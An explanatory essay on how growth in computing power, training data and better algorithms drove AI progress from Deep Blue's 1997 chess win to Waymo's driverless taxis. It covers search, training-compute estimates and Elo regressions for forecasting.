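# From chess search to autonomous driving: how growth in computing power and data drove AI progress, and what it implies for forecasting

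## What changed between Deep Blue and the driverless taxi

Deep Blue, a chess computer that IBM developed in the mid-1990s, beat the reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5 to 2.5 in a six-game match in May 1997. In October 2020 Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened a commercial ride-hailing service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, using cars with no human driver. Over those 23 years, the computing power used in AI systems and the amount of data available to train them grew enormously. Researchers disagree about how much of the progress came from this growth and how much from better methods. The answer matters for forecasting because growth in hardware and data is fairly easy to project a few years ahead, but such projections are a useful guide to what AI systems will do next only if that growth, rather than new ideas, drove most of the progress.

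"Compute" here means the number of arithmetic operations that a computation uses, usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). More compute explains only part of the progress from Deep Blue to the driverless taxi, because the method also changed. Deep Blue looked ahead through billions of chess positions and scored them without a neural network, using rules that people had mostly written and tuned by hand. The cars relied for much of their work on neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from fitting a very large set of numbers to recorded examples. A straight line from Deep Blue to the cars therefore connects two different kinds of machine and does not show the growth of a single method.

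### How a chess program of 1997 chose a move

A chess program does roughly two kinds of work. It looks ahead to possible future positions, and it estimates how good each one is (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*). These positions form a tree, with the current position at the root and a branch for each legal move, then for each reply, and so on. Depth is measured in plies, where a ply is one move by one player. At some depth the program stops, scores each final position, and works backwards, assuming that each side picks the move that is best for itself. It then plays the move with the best guaranteed result.

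The score comes from an evaluation function. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), the team's own account of the machine, describes this function as essentially a sum of values for about 8,000 patterns that the machine's chips could recognise. Some patterns were as simple as a particular piece on a particular square. Others combined several facts. For example, the value of a rook on a given column depended on whether pawns blocked the column, how central it was, and whether it pointed towards the enemy king. The team created and tuned the large majority of these values by hand.

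Alpha-beta search makes looking ahead practical by skipping replies that cannot change the program's choice. Suppose the program, playing White, has found that move A leaves it half a pawn ahead against the best defence. It then tries move B, and the first reply it examines wins a knight for Black. B is already worse than A, however strong Black's other replies are, so the program skips them and goes on to the next move. It makes the same final choice as if it had examined every reply.

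With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, six plies (three moves by each side) give 35⁶ lines of play, or about 1.8 billion. Pruning saves the most work when the program happens to try the strongest move first every time. In that ideal case, it needs only one refutation for each bad move, and the number of final positions falls to 35³ + 35³ − 1, or about 86,000. The work still grows exponentially, but each further ply multiplies it by about six on average (the square root of 35) instead of 35.

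Campbell and his co-authors report that a three-minute search took Deep Blue to an average depth of 12.2 plies, counting only the depth to which it examined every line. Its long searches in the 1997 match averaged 126 million positions a second, so three minutes covered about 23 billion positions. With ideal pruning, a twelve-ply search would need about 3.7 billion positions, and with no pruning it would have taken roughly 850 years at the same speed. Part of the gap between the actual and ideal counts arose because Deep Blue deliberately followed forcing sequences, such as checks and the replies they compel, well beyond its normal depth. The team found that this typically reduced the uniform depth by two plies.

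Deep Blue ran on a 30-processor IBM computer with 480 custom chess chips. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) reports that each chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, which adds up to about a billion for the whole machine. The real speed was far lower because it is hard to keep all the chips busy with useful parts of one tree. Campbell and colleagues put the efficiency of the full parallel search at only about 8 to 12 percent. The often-quoted 200 million positions a second was the machine's speed in quiet positions. So even for a single, well-documented system, there are several defensible estimates of how much compute it used.

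Playing strength has a better-defined scale, the Elo rating. If one player is rated D points above another, the expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), where a draw counts as half a point. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives about 0.91. The Deep Blue team planned its hardware on the rule that a tenfold increase in speed added about 200 points, as Thompson and colleagues report. Under ideal pruning, that increase adds about 1.3 plies to the search depth. By the team's rule, gaining another 200 points requires another tenfold increase in speed, which is why steady gains in chess strength could require exponential growth in computing power.

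*A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) estimates that Kasparov looked at about two positions a second. Deep Blue was about a hundred million times faster, yet it won the six-game match by only one point. Whatever Kasparov relied on instead of speed evidently made up for a great deal of computing power.

### From searching at each move to training in advance

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. For a driving task, the input might be the brightness values of a camera image. The network multiplies these by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the output to another layer, which repeats the process with different weights. The final output might be the probability that the image contains a pedestrian, or a path for the car to follow.

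At the start the weights are random, so the output is useless. During training, the developers feed in a batch of examples for which they have the right answers, such as images that people have labelled. A formula called the loss measures how far the outputs are from those answers. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates, for every weight at once, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss and by how much. The training program shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, takes the next batch, and repeats the process a very large number of times. In imitation learning, the right answer is whatever a human driver or player did in the recorded situation.

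This changes where the compute goes. Training compute is what the developers spend once to fit the parameters, and run-time compute is what the finished system spends each time it chooses an action. A rough calculation gives a sense of the ratio. For a simple network in which every weight takes part once per example, running it costs about 2 operations per weight, and a training step costs about 6. Take a hypothetical network of 10 million weights and train it by going 50 times through a million images. Training uses about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations. A single decision afterwards uses 2 × 10⁷, about 150 million times less. (A large fleet can still use more compute in total than the training did. At ten decisions a second, one car would match the training bill in about six months of continuous driving, and a thousand cars would do so in a little over four hours.)

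Deep Blue relied mainly on computation during the game. It searched billions of positions for each move, so faster chips directly improved its play. With a trained network, a developer can do the heavy computation beforehand in a data centre, then run the result in a car that has a fraction of a second and a limited power supply for each decision. The two approaches can also be combined. AlphaGo, which later mastered the board game Go, used trained networks to guide a search.

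Training also makes data a necessary input, because a network can do nothing without examples to learn from. Deep Blue used data too, but it would still have played strong chess without recorded games, since the rules and the evaluation function were enough to run the search. It drew on a database of 700,000 games to favour opening moves that strong players preferred, with bonuses of up to half a pawn. The team also used an automated learning method to check the weights for the pawns that shelter the king, found that the hand-set values were systematically too low, and raised them before the 1997 match.

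### The events in order

- May 1997: Deep Blue beats Kasparov.
- March 2004 to November 2007: DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, holds three races for vehicles without drivers. In the first, across the Mojave Desert, the best entrant covers little more than seven miles of a course of about 140. In October 2005 five vehicles finish a desert course of 132 miles. In November 2007 six complete a mock city course on a disused air base, among other moving cars.
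- Autumn 2012: AlexNet, a neural network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained on two graphics processors and about 1.2 million labelled photographs, wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin.
- March 2016: AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one.
- October 2017: Waymo starts testing minivans on public roads near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat.
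- October 2020: Waymo opens its driverless service in the Phoenix area to the general public.

The date of "the first driverless car" depends on what one counts. Waymo (2020) describes a ride in October 2015 in which Steve Mahan, who is blind, travelled through Austin, Texas, in a small car with a top speed of 25 mph, and calls it the world's first ride in a self-driving car on public roads. Waymo (2017) announced that autumn's tests as driving "without anyone in the driver's seat", which was accurate, but an employee still sat in the back, as Krisher reported in *Waymo rolls out autonomous vans without human drivers* (2017). From the summer of 2019, a few hundred selected customers had rides without a safety driver, under non-disclosure agreements, according to Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020). When the service opened to the public in 2020, Waymo's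 *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* (2020) described the public hailing cars that no human controlled, either on board or remotely. The gap after Deep Blue is therefore 18, 20, 22 or 23 years. Anyone who scores a forecast about self-driving cars has to pick one of these dates first, and the choice depends mostly on how much reliability and scale they require, since a car had already managed one ride in 2015.

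### Why driving is harder for a machine

A chess program has complete information about the game, which consists of the position of every piece and a few facts about earlier moves. A driverless car has to infer its situation from noisy sensors, and what they can't detect, such as a child behind a parked van, may matter most.

Looking ahead is also harder in driving than in chess. The rules of chess determine exactly what position follows from each move, so Deep Blue could search twelve plies deep without accumulating errors in its simulation. No comparable rules determine what other road users will do. A cyclist may wobble, wave the car through or ignore a red light, and the chances depend on where the cyclist is looking and on what the car does. A driving system also can't assume, as a chess program does, that the other side always makes the most damaging move, because a car that planned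 for the worst possible action by everyone around it would never pull out. Developers can build traffic simulators, but these are approximations, and a driving system can do well in simulation by relying on something the simulator gets wrong.

Mistakes are more serious in driving than in chess. Deep Blue lost one of the six games in 1997 and still won the match, but good driving later doesn't make up for a collision. Developers also can't let a driving system learn by crashing real cars, and dangerous situations are rare, so ordinary driving supplies few examples of them. A car also has less time to decide. The match rules gave Deep Blue about three minutes a move, while a car often has well under a second.

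### Moravec's paradox

Roboticists noticed this contrast long before 1997. Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This observation is now called Moravec's paradox. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec estimated that the average computer of the day was roughly a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception and at controlling movement in the real world.

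Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain do these things very efficiently, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and people are not, in absolute terms, very good at it. He also attributed the gap largely to a lack of computing power. By comparing the nerve circuits of the retina with computer-vision programs, he estimated that matching one retina would take a billion operations a second, the capacity of a leading supercomputer at the time, and by extrapolation that matching a whole brain would take ten trillion. These figures are uncertain. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) uses the number of synapses and how often they fire to estimate 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second for the brain, ten to a thousand times Moravec's number.

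Erdil accepts much of the evolutionary explanation but emphasizes algorithms over hardware. He attributes differences in performance to compute, data and algorithms. Current AI systems match or exceed the brain in compute and data, so the brain must still have better algorithms for some tasks, most likely those that evolution has selected for strongly over a long time, such as perception and movement. Much more data than a person could take in over a lifetime can partly make up for worse algorithms.

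*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (Narayanan, 2026) rejects the paradox as a guide. Narayanan argues that nobody has tested it and that the apparent pattern comes from which tasks researchers find interesting. Researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, like judging the brightness of an image, and tasks that are hopeless for both, like predicting stock prices. Among the tasks that remain, the ones that are easy for people will seem to be hard for machines, and vice versa. He thinks the distinction that matters is between closed domains with fully specified rules, such as chess, and open ones.

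The selection argument seems right, and it applies to chess and driving, which are both famous because they were interesting challenges. Two problems solved in the predicted order are weak support for a general law. The closed-versus-open distinction predicts the same order without relying on a theory of evolution. Still, Narayanan's account of computer vision lends some support to Moravec's view that hardware was the obstacle. He writes that the scientific ideas behind deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) were largely in place by the 1980s, but that the breakthrough of 2012–2013 was not possible until researchers used graphics processors. The breakthrough also needed more than a million labelled photographs, so it is a poor example of progress from compute alone.

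### The problem of attribution

Even Deep Blue's improvement between its two matches with Kasparov is hard to divide between faster hardware and better evaluation. The 1996 version had 216 chips, searched 50 to 100 million positions a second, recognised around 6,400 features and lost 4–2. The 1997 version had 480 chips, about twice the speed, over 8,000 features and a redesigned evaluation function, and it won. The difference between the two match scores is equivalent to a swing of about 180 Elo points. Under the team's planning rule, doubling the speed should add about 60. One could credit the other 120 to the new evaluation function, on which Campbell and colleagues say they spent the vast majority of their time between the matches. But six-game matches are far too short for this calculation to mean much, and Kasparov's form may also have changed.

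People close to the field have disagreed about what drove progress in game programs. In *A Self-Learning Evolutionary Chess Program*, Fogel, Hays and colleagues (2004) argued that progress in chess programs had come most directly from faster hardware, along with straightforward software optimisation, and owed little to artificial intelligence. Schaeffer credited advances in game programs to a better understanding of the problems and major algorithmic insights as well as to hardware. Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, called their speed important but secondary.

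Progress in driving has more possible causes than progress in chess. Between the first desert race and the Phoenix service, processors became faster, companies recorded more miles, neural networks replaced older methods of recognising objects, laser and radar sensors improved, and investors put in far more money. Because all of these changed together, a correlation between any one of them and performance is weak evidence that it caused the improvement. They also depend on each other. Money buys compute, data and engineers, and good results attract more money. Graphics processors made it worthwhile to train large networks, which made it worthwhile to collect more data. If a system needs both compute and data to work at all, there is no unique way to divide the credit between them.

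Some kinds of evidence isolate the causes of progress better than others. Records of compute and data show how much each input grew, which limits how much progress it could explain. Historical regressions use the fact that programs from the same period ran on machines of very different speeds. Experiments are cleaner because a researcher can hold the program fixed and change only the thinking time, the number of parameters or the amount of training data, though usually over a narrower range than history covered. For cars, case histories can identify which parts of a system its engineers trained and which they wrote by hand, while road records measure how reliable the whole system became but don't isolate a cause. Old forecasts instead test whether someone who knew the compute trend at the time could have used it to predict what would happen and when.

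## How fast computing power and training data grew, 1997 to 2026

Developers rarely publish how many operations a training run took, so most figures for training compute are other people's estimates. Estimators either calculate the number of operations from the network's design and training data, or multiply the speed of the hardware by the time it ran.

### Estimating the compute in a training run

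A training step takes about three times as many operations as the forward pass, in which the network turns one example into an output. Backpropagation accounts for the other two thirds, because at each layer the program has to calculate how the loss depends on the weights and also how it depends on the layer's inputs, and each calculation takes roughly as many operations as the forward pass did. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, therefore gives this rule:

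training compute ≈ 3 × operations per forward pass × number of examples × passes through the data

The hardware method works even when the network's design is secret:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × seconds × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach. They fall short of their peak largely because they wait for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large training runs.

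Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI applied both methods to AlexNet in *AI and Compute* (2018). The network needed about 1.5 billion operations per image, and its developers trained it with 90 passes through 1.2 million images. Multiplying these figures and the factor of three gives about 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The hardware method gives about 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, based on two graphics processors with a peak of 1.58 trillion operations a second each, running for five and a half days at an assumed utilization of 33 percent. Amodei and Hernandez found that the methods often agree this well when both are possible, though they only aimed to be right within a factor of two or three.

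Training compute is much harder to estimate for recent commercial models, because their developers disclose less. Epoch AI attaches a 90 percent interval to each estimate. The interval is a factor of 3 either way if the developer reported everything needed, 10 if someone had to guess at an ambiguous detail, and 31 if the estimate is mostly guesswork. GPT-4, OpenAI's large language model of 2023, falls into the last group, since Epoch AI had only second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. (A language model is a network that learns to predict the next piece of a text.) If compute doubles every six months, an error of 31 times amounts to about two and a half years of growth. Such estimates are therefore good enough to measure a trend over a decade, but poor for comparing two models from the same year.

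### How fast training compute grew

Amodei and Hernandez examined about 15 well-known results from 2012 to 2018 and found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned through self-play (games against copies of itself), used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet had five years earlier. In a later addendum, OpenAI extended the series back to 1959 and found that compute doubled about every two years until 2012. That roughly matches Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

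In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) examined 123 milestone systems and found a slower modern trend. They estimated that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 (range 17 to 29) and every 5.6 months from 2010 to 2022 (range 5.0 to 6.2). The estimate for the early period is based on only 19 systems spread over nearly six decades.

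The gap between the 3.4-month and 5.6-month doubling times comes mostly from which systems the researchers put on one trend line. Sevilla and colleagues argue that in late 2015 a few large companies began a separate group of very large models, starting with AlphaGo, that used 100 to 1,000 times more compute than ordinary research systems of the time. AlexNet is an ordinary system and AlphaGo Zero is in the large group. At the slower rate, compute would grow by a factor of roughly 1,500 to 2,000 in five years. Reaching 300,000 takes a further factor of about 150 to 200, roughly the size of the jump between the groups. So the 3.4-month figure seems to combine a steady trend with a one-off jump in budgets, and anyone who projected it forward was assuming that the jump would repeat. However, Sevilla and colleagues say that they first chose the large models by intuition and aren't confident in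 the distinction.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020 (90 percent interval 4 to 6), or doubled every 5.2 months. In the July 2026 version of the page, the largest known training run was for Grok 4, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is a billion times the compute used to train AlexNet thirteen years earlier, which also averages about one doubling every five months.

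The growth rate still depends on which models are included. In its review of data up to May 2024, Epoch AI found that training compute grew 4.1 times a year for all notable models since 2010, 5.3 times for models among the ten largest when released, and 9.5 times for language models since 2017, which started small and were catching up. Growth among the largest models slowed to about 4.2 times a year after 2018, or 3.3 if AlphaGo Zero and a close relative, AlphaGo Master, are included. Epoch AI left these two out because most of their compute went on playing games to generate training data, but they are among the most relevant systems for a history that runs from Deep Blue through AlphaGo.

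Even so, the trend could be projected. The same review reconstructs what someone would have predicted in mid-2020, when the largest language model was GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Data from before that date supported growth of roughly 3 to 7 times a year. Those rates give about 10²⁵ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP by GPT-4's release in March 2023, and Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵. That estimate is uncertain, so this is a loose test.

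These figures cover only each system's final training run. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a shorter account of the Sevilla paper, explains that researchers generally don't report the compute used for experiments and failed attempts. Those can make up most of the total. Epoch AI estimates that final runs took about 12 percent of the Chinese developer MiniMax's spending on research compute in 2025, excluding one family of video models, and that OpenAI's share was similar. If the share has changed over the years, the trend in final runs misstates how fast total compute grew.

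### What the trend implies for 1997 to 2017

The twenty years from Deep Blue's match to Waymo's first tests with an empty driver's seat straddle the change in trend. Take a doubling time of 20 months for the first 13 years and 6 months for the other 7:

- 1997 to 2010: 156 months ÷ 20 = 7.8 doublings, a factor of about 223
- 2010 to 2017: 84 months ÷ 6 = 14 doublings, a factor of 16,384
- together: about 3.7 million

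The product depends heavily on the doubling times. It is about half a million with the longest doubling times in both ranges from Sevilla and colleagues, and about 66 million with the shortest.

The figure also describes milestone machine-learning systems in general, not the ratio of a Waymo car's training compute to that of Deep Blue, which had hardly any.

If the 20-month doubling had continued to 2017, total growth would have been a factor of 2¹², or about 4,100. Better chips would have delivered roughly that much, and a forecaster in 1997 could have foreseen it from Moore's law. The change of pace after 2010 contributed the remaining factor of about 900. It reflects decisions to move training to graphics processors, to use many of them at once, and to pay for it. Those decisions depended on people discovering that large neural networks were worth the money.

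### Chips, budgets and longer runs

Epoch AI measured where the extra compute for recent models came from by fitting separate trends to frontier models since 2018. Each year, the speed of each chip grew by a factor of 1.41, the number of chips by 1.69 and the length of the training run by 1.53. These factors multiply, so their shares of the growth can be compared using logarithms. Faster chips account for about 27 percent, more chips for 41 percent and longer runs for 33 percent. Together the three factors give growth of 3.6 times a year, a little below the 4.2 measured directly, because some details are missing for many models.

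Training compute equals the budget times the compute that each dollar buys, so its growth can also be split between those two factors. According to Epoch AI's latest figures, training costs have grown 3.5 times a year, and chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023. Multiplying these rates gives 5.2, close to the observed growth of 5 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, bigger budgets account for about three quarters of the growth and cheaper computation for one quarter. Longer training runs shouldn't be counted as a third factor, because running the same chips for twice as long costs about twice as much, which the budget already includes.

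The match is partly luck, because the figures cover different periods. Price-performance barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled when buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Estimates of cost growth also vary. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 95 percent interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* estimates 0.49 orders of magnitude a year for 2009 to 2022, or a factor of about 3.1. In all of these estimates, budgets grew much faster than the amount of computing power a dollar buys. A projection of training compute therefore depends mainly on how much companies will be willing to spend, and less on chips.

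### Driving data

Driving data is harder to track than compute, because companies keep most of it private and what an hour of recording contains varies widely. The table gives sizes for some widely used public sets and two internal ones. Most of the hour counts come from *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025), an Nvidia study. The figure for KITTI, an early benchmark recorded in Karlsruhe, comes from *PAVE* (2025), and the one for Waymo's internal set comes from *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025).

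| Dataset | Year | Hours of driving |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 2012 | 1.5 |
| nuScenes | 2019 | 15 |
| Lyft's prediction dataset | 2020 | 1,001 |
| Waymo Open Motion | 2021 | 574 |
| nuPlan | 2021 | 1,282 |
| Nvidia, internal | 2025 | over 8,000 |
| Waymo, internal | 2025 | 447,000 |

The increase from top to bottom is 300,000-fold in 13 years, or a doubling about every eight and a half months. I would not put much weight on that rate, because it compares a small public benchmark with a private company archive. Even for public datasets, hours are counted in different ways. *PAVE* lists nuScenes at 5.5 hours, the total length of the 1,000 short scenes that its developers selected from about 15 hours of recordings.

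The content of the recordings matters as much as their length. Nvidia's recordings are images from three cameras. Waymo's training examples contain no images, only the positions of road users, the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights, which other software had already extracted. Waymo's set has more than 50 times as many hours as Nvidia's but covers only about 22 times the distance, because Waymo's cars spent their time in slow city traffic. Baniodeh and colleagues cut 541 million training examples from Waymo's recordings, but each lasts 16 seconds and starts only 1.5 seconds after the one before, so neighbouring examples share most of their content.

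Training data has grown fastest where nobody has to label it by hand. *Creating Impactful Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2026) describes a shift from human labels in the benchmarks of 2012 to 2017 towards automatic labels in recent large planning datasets. To imitate a driver's path, a model needs only the recording of where the car went next. Datasets with detailed maps and several kinds of sensor have stayed small. The one in *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026), recorded in Karlsruhe and two other German cities, has 11.8 hours. Camera footage is cheaper to collect, and *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) used recordings from 28 countries that the company NATIX had gathered in about half a year. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) mentions an open Nvidia dataset of more than 1,700 hours.

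In *One Thousand and One Hours* (2020), Lyft's researchers described their dataset as the largest of its kind and suggested that tens of thousands or even millions of hours of driving data might be desirable. Five years later, Waymo trained on 447,000 hours, or 51 years of continuous driving.

Customer cars produce far more than that. In May 2016, Quartz reported that Tesla had data from 780 million miles and was adding a million miles every ten hours (cited in *Test-Time Coverage*, 2026). At that pace, Tesla's customers covered the 5.6 million miles in Waymo's set about every two and a half days. But a fleet's mileage is a poor measure of its training data, because the manufacturer doesn't keep a full sensor recording of every mile. Rivian's cars, for example, upload only events that seem important or interesting, according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*. This probably discards little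 of value, since most miles are uneventful, but it means mileage totals and dataset hours don't belong in one series.

### Computers in cars

Computing power in cars has grown much more slowly than in data centres. A car's computer has to stay within limits on power, cooling and cost, and a developer can't make up for a slow chip by running it for months, as in training. Nvidia rates its Xavier chip for cars (2018) at 30 trillion operations a second, Orin (2022) at 254 trillion and Thor (2025) at about 1,000 trillion. Tesla rated the computer it introduced in 2019 at 144 trillion.

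From Xavier to Thor, peak speed rose by a factor of about 33 in seven years, doubling every 17 months. Over the same time, the 4.2-fold annual growth that Epoch AI found for frontier models would multiply training compute by about 23,000. The comparison is rough, since the frontier models are mostly language models and the car figures are peak speeds for low-precision arithmetic. Still, a gap this large suggests that, to the extent hardware was the limit, driving systems could gain much more from more training compute than from more onboard compute.

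### Algorithmic progress as a third input

Better methods can substitute for compute. Researchers measure this by calculating how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same performance. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that matching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less training compute in 2019 than in 2012, a halving every 16 months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute language models needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. Over ten years, halving every 14 months would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 380, and halving every 5 months would cut it by a factor of about 17 million.

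Part of this spread may come from treating algorithmic progress as a single number. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested individual innovations on small models and could explain a gain of less than 100-fold between 2012 and 2023, against an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. They attribute most of the difference to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, whose advantage over older designs grows with compute. If that is right, a large part of algorithmic progress only helps those who also scale up, and the effects of algorithms and compute can't be separated cleanly. Epoch AI's estimate that scale accounts for about two thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade to 2024 presumably depends on separating them.

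In November 2026 OpenAI published how well its successive models predict text after initial training alone. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, hardly differ. He concludes that OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before answering, though he cautions that differences in test data and in how models split up text can distort such scores. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The sample efficiency black hole*, argues that models have hardly become better at learning from a given amount of data, and that most of the gains came from more and better data, much of it produced with large amounts of compute. On his account, some of what would count as algorithmic progress in a regression is really growth in data.

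These estimates all come from image recognition and language, where everyone can test on the same benchmark. There is no strong reason to expect the same rates in driving, where performance depends on rare events.

### Quantities that cannot share an axis

The 2.5-billion-fold ratio between Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second and AlexNet's 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP is meaningless because the two figures measure different things. Positions per second is a speed counted in chess positions, and the number of arithmetic operations behind each position depends on the program. Operations per second is also a speed, and describes a chip's peak performance. Training FLOP is the total number of operations in a training run, so a slow machine can reach the same figure as a fast one by running for longer.

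Comparing Deep Blue with a driving computer would require converting chess positions into operations, and the result would depend on how one counts the work of circuits built only for chess. Comparing it with a training run raises another problem, because the computation that made Deep Blue strong took place during the game.

Even a single unit of computing power can mislead when hardware changes. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, describes two Epoch AI measures of all the AI chips sold up to mid-2026. Total peak 8-bit operations per second had grown 2.6 times in a year, while the estimated capacity to serve AI agents, which also depends on memory and on the connections between chips, had grown 4.6 times. When Epoch AI checked the second measure against a real model, one of the newest chips delivered about half the predicted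 output.

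## Historical records of chess and Go: playing strength against computing power

Comparing programs within a single game largely avoids the problem of incompatible units. Chess and Go programs both have Elo ratings, and many also have some record of the machine's speed, so researchers can plot strength against speed and measure the slope. Thompson and colleagues did this for both games and concluded that computing power accounts for most of the improvement. Grace had earlier reviewed similar records in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and attributed only about half of the improvement to hardware. Much of the difference between the two estimates comes from a few numbers that are easy to check.

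### The data and the fitted lines

The chess data consist of 31 observations from 1957 to 2019, each pairing a program's rating with the number of positions it searched per second. For Go, Thompson and colleagues used 104 programs and measured computing power in gigaflops (billions of floating-point operations per second). Neil Thompson explained in MIT News' *Q&A* that most research on the value of computers looks at spending, but this year's chip may cost the same as last year's and be much more powerful. Measuring computing power directly avoids guessing at a correction for quality.

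For each game the researchers fitted a line of this form:

Elo rating = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

The slope b is the number of rating points associated with a tenfold increase in computing power. Changing the unit of computing power changes only the constant a, so the two slopes are roughly comparable even though computing power is measured in positions for one and in arithmetic operations for the other.

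| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 31 | 104 |
| Elo points per tenfold increase | 242 | 246 |
| Variation in ratings that the line explains | 88% | 49% |
| Yearly growth of computing power (orders of magnitude) | 0.14 | about 0.3 |
| Yearly gain in Elo points | 37.6 | 84 |

Positions per second depends on software as well as hardware. On the same machine, a faster routine for generating moves raises the figure, while adding chess knowledge to the evaluation function may lower it. The figure is also uncertain for individual machines. Deep Blue's is usually given as 200 million, but it was 126 million in long searches, and the choice between the two shifts its predicted rating on the fitted line by about 49 points.

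The fitted slope for chess, 242 points, is about a fifth higher than the Deep Blue team's planning figure of 200 points per tenfold increase in speed. The team was estimating how much stronger a given design would become on faster hardware. The fitted slope compares programs from different decades, so it also includes any improvement in methods over that time. If 200 points is right for a fixed program, better methods probably account for the other 42.

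The difference of 42 points greatly changes estimates of how much compute a goal requires. In 1989 Kasparov easily beat Deep Thought, a predecessor of Deep Blue that had earned a rating above 2650 over 25 games the year before, according to Hsu. Hsu and Campbell put the gap between the players at roughly 350 points, and thought Kasparov could effectively have been playing another 200 points higher because he had studied the computer's games. By the team's own rule of 200 points per tenfold increase in speed, closing a gap of 550 points with speed alone would have required a machine 10^(550/200), or about 560, times faster. At 242 points per tenfold increase, a machine about 190 times faster would have been enough.

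### Why steady gains needed exponential growth

On the fitted line, every doubling of speed adds 242 × log₁₀2, or about 73 points. If a developer started with one computer and added an identical one each year, and the computers shared the work perfectly, the second would add 73 points and the eleventh only 10. Chess ratings rose fairly steadily over six decades because computing power grew by a similar factor each year, about 1.4 on average.

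Whether this amounts to diminishing returns depends on the scale. Elo is itself logarithmic, since a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one (the ratio of the points a player can expect to win to those it can expect to lose). Putting the fitted line into the Elo formula gives:

odds against a fixed opponent ∝ (computing power)^(242/400) ≈ (computing power)^0.6

Each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the odds of winning by about four. The blogger srconstantin, reviewing AI progress in 2017, observed that linear growth in Elo is equivalent to exponential growth in these odds. Grace notes more generally that progress that is slowing on one measure is always accelerating on some other. As a chess program gets faster, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially while its rating grows linearly, and it's not obvious which measure to care about.

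Forecasters therefore can't tell from the slope alone whether the next tenfold increase in computing power will matter in practice. A gain of 242 points raises a program's expected score from 50 to 80 percent against an equal opponent, but only from 1 to about 4 percent against one rated 800 points higher.

### Growth accounting

Growth accounting splits a yearly gain between its inputs. For chess, the calculation is:

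0.14 orders of magnitude a year × 242 points = 34 points a year

The chess programs gained 37.6 points a year. Growth in computing power is associated with about 90 percent of that gain, which leaves under 4 points a year for everything else. The same calculation for Go gives 0.3 × 246, or about 74 of the 84 points gained each year (88 percent).

The Go result is consistent with the fitted line explaining only 49 percent of the variation in Go ratings, because the two percentages measure different things. The explained variation depends on how far individual programs lie from the line. The growth calculation uses only the slope and the average yearly rates, so programs can lie far above and below the line without much effect on the growth calculation.

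Grace describes a 2008 test that illustrates how large this scatter can be. MoGo, then one of the best Go programs, chose moves by simulating many games to the end from the current position. It played about as well with 64 simulated games per move as another program, FatMan, did with 1,024. Given the slope for Go, a 16-fold difference in computing power corresponds to about 300 points, so two programs of the same date could differ by roughly that much on the same amount of compute. Such differences in program quality lower the explained variation but don't change the average trend, as long as the good programs did not systematically run on faster machines.

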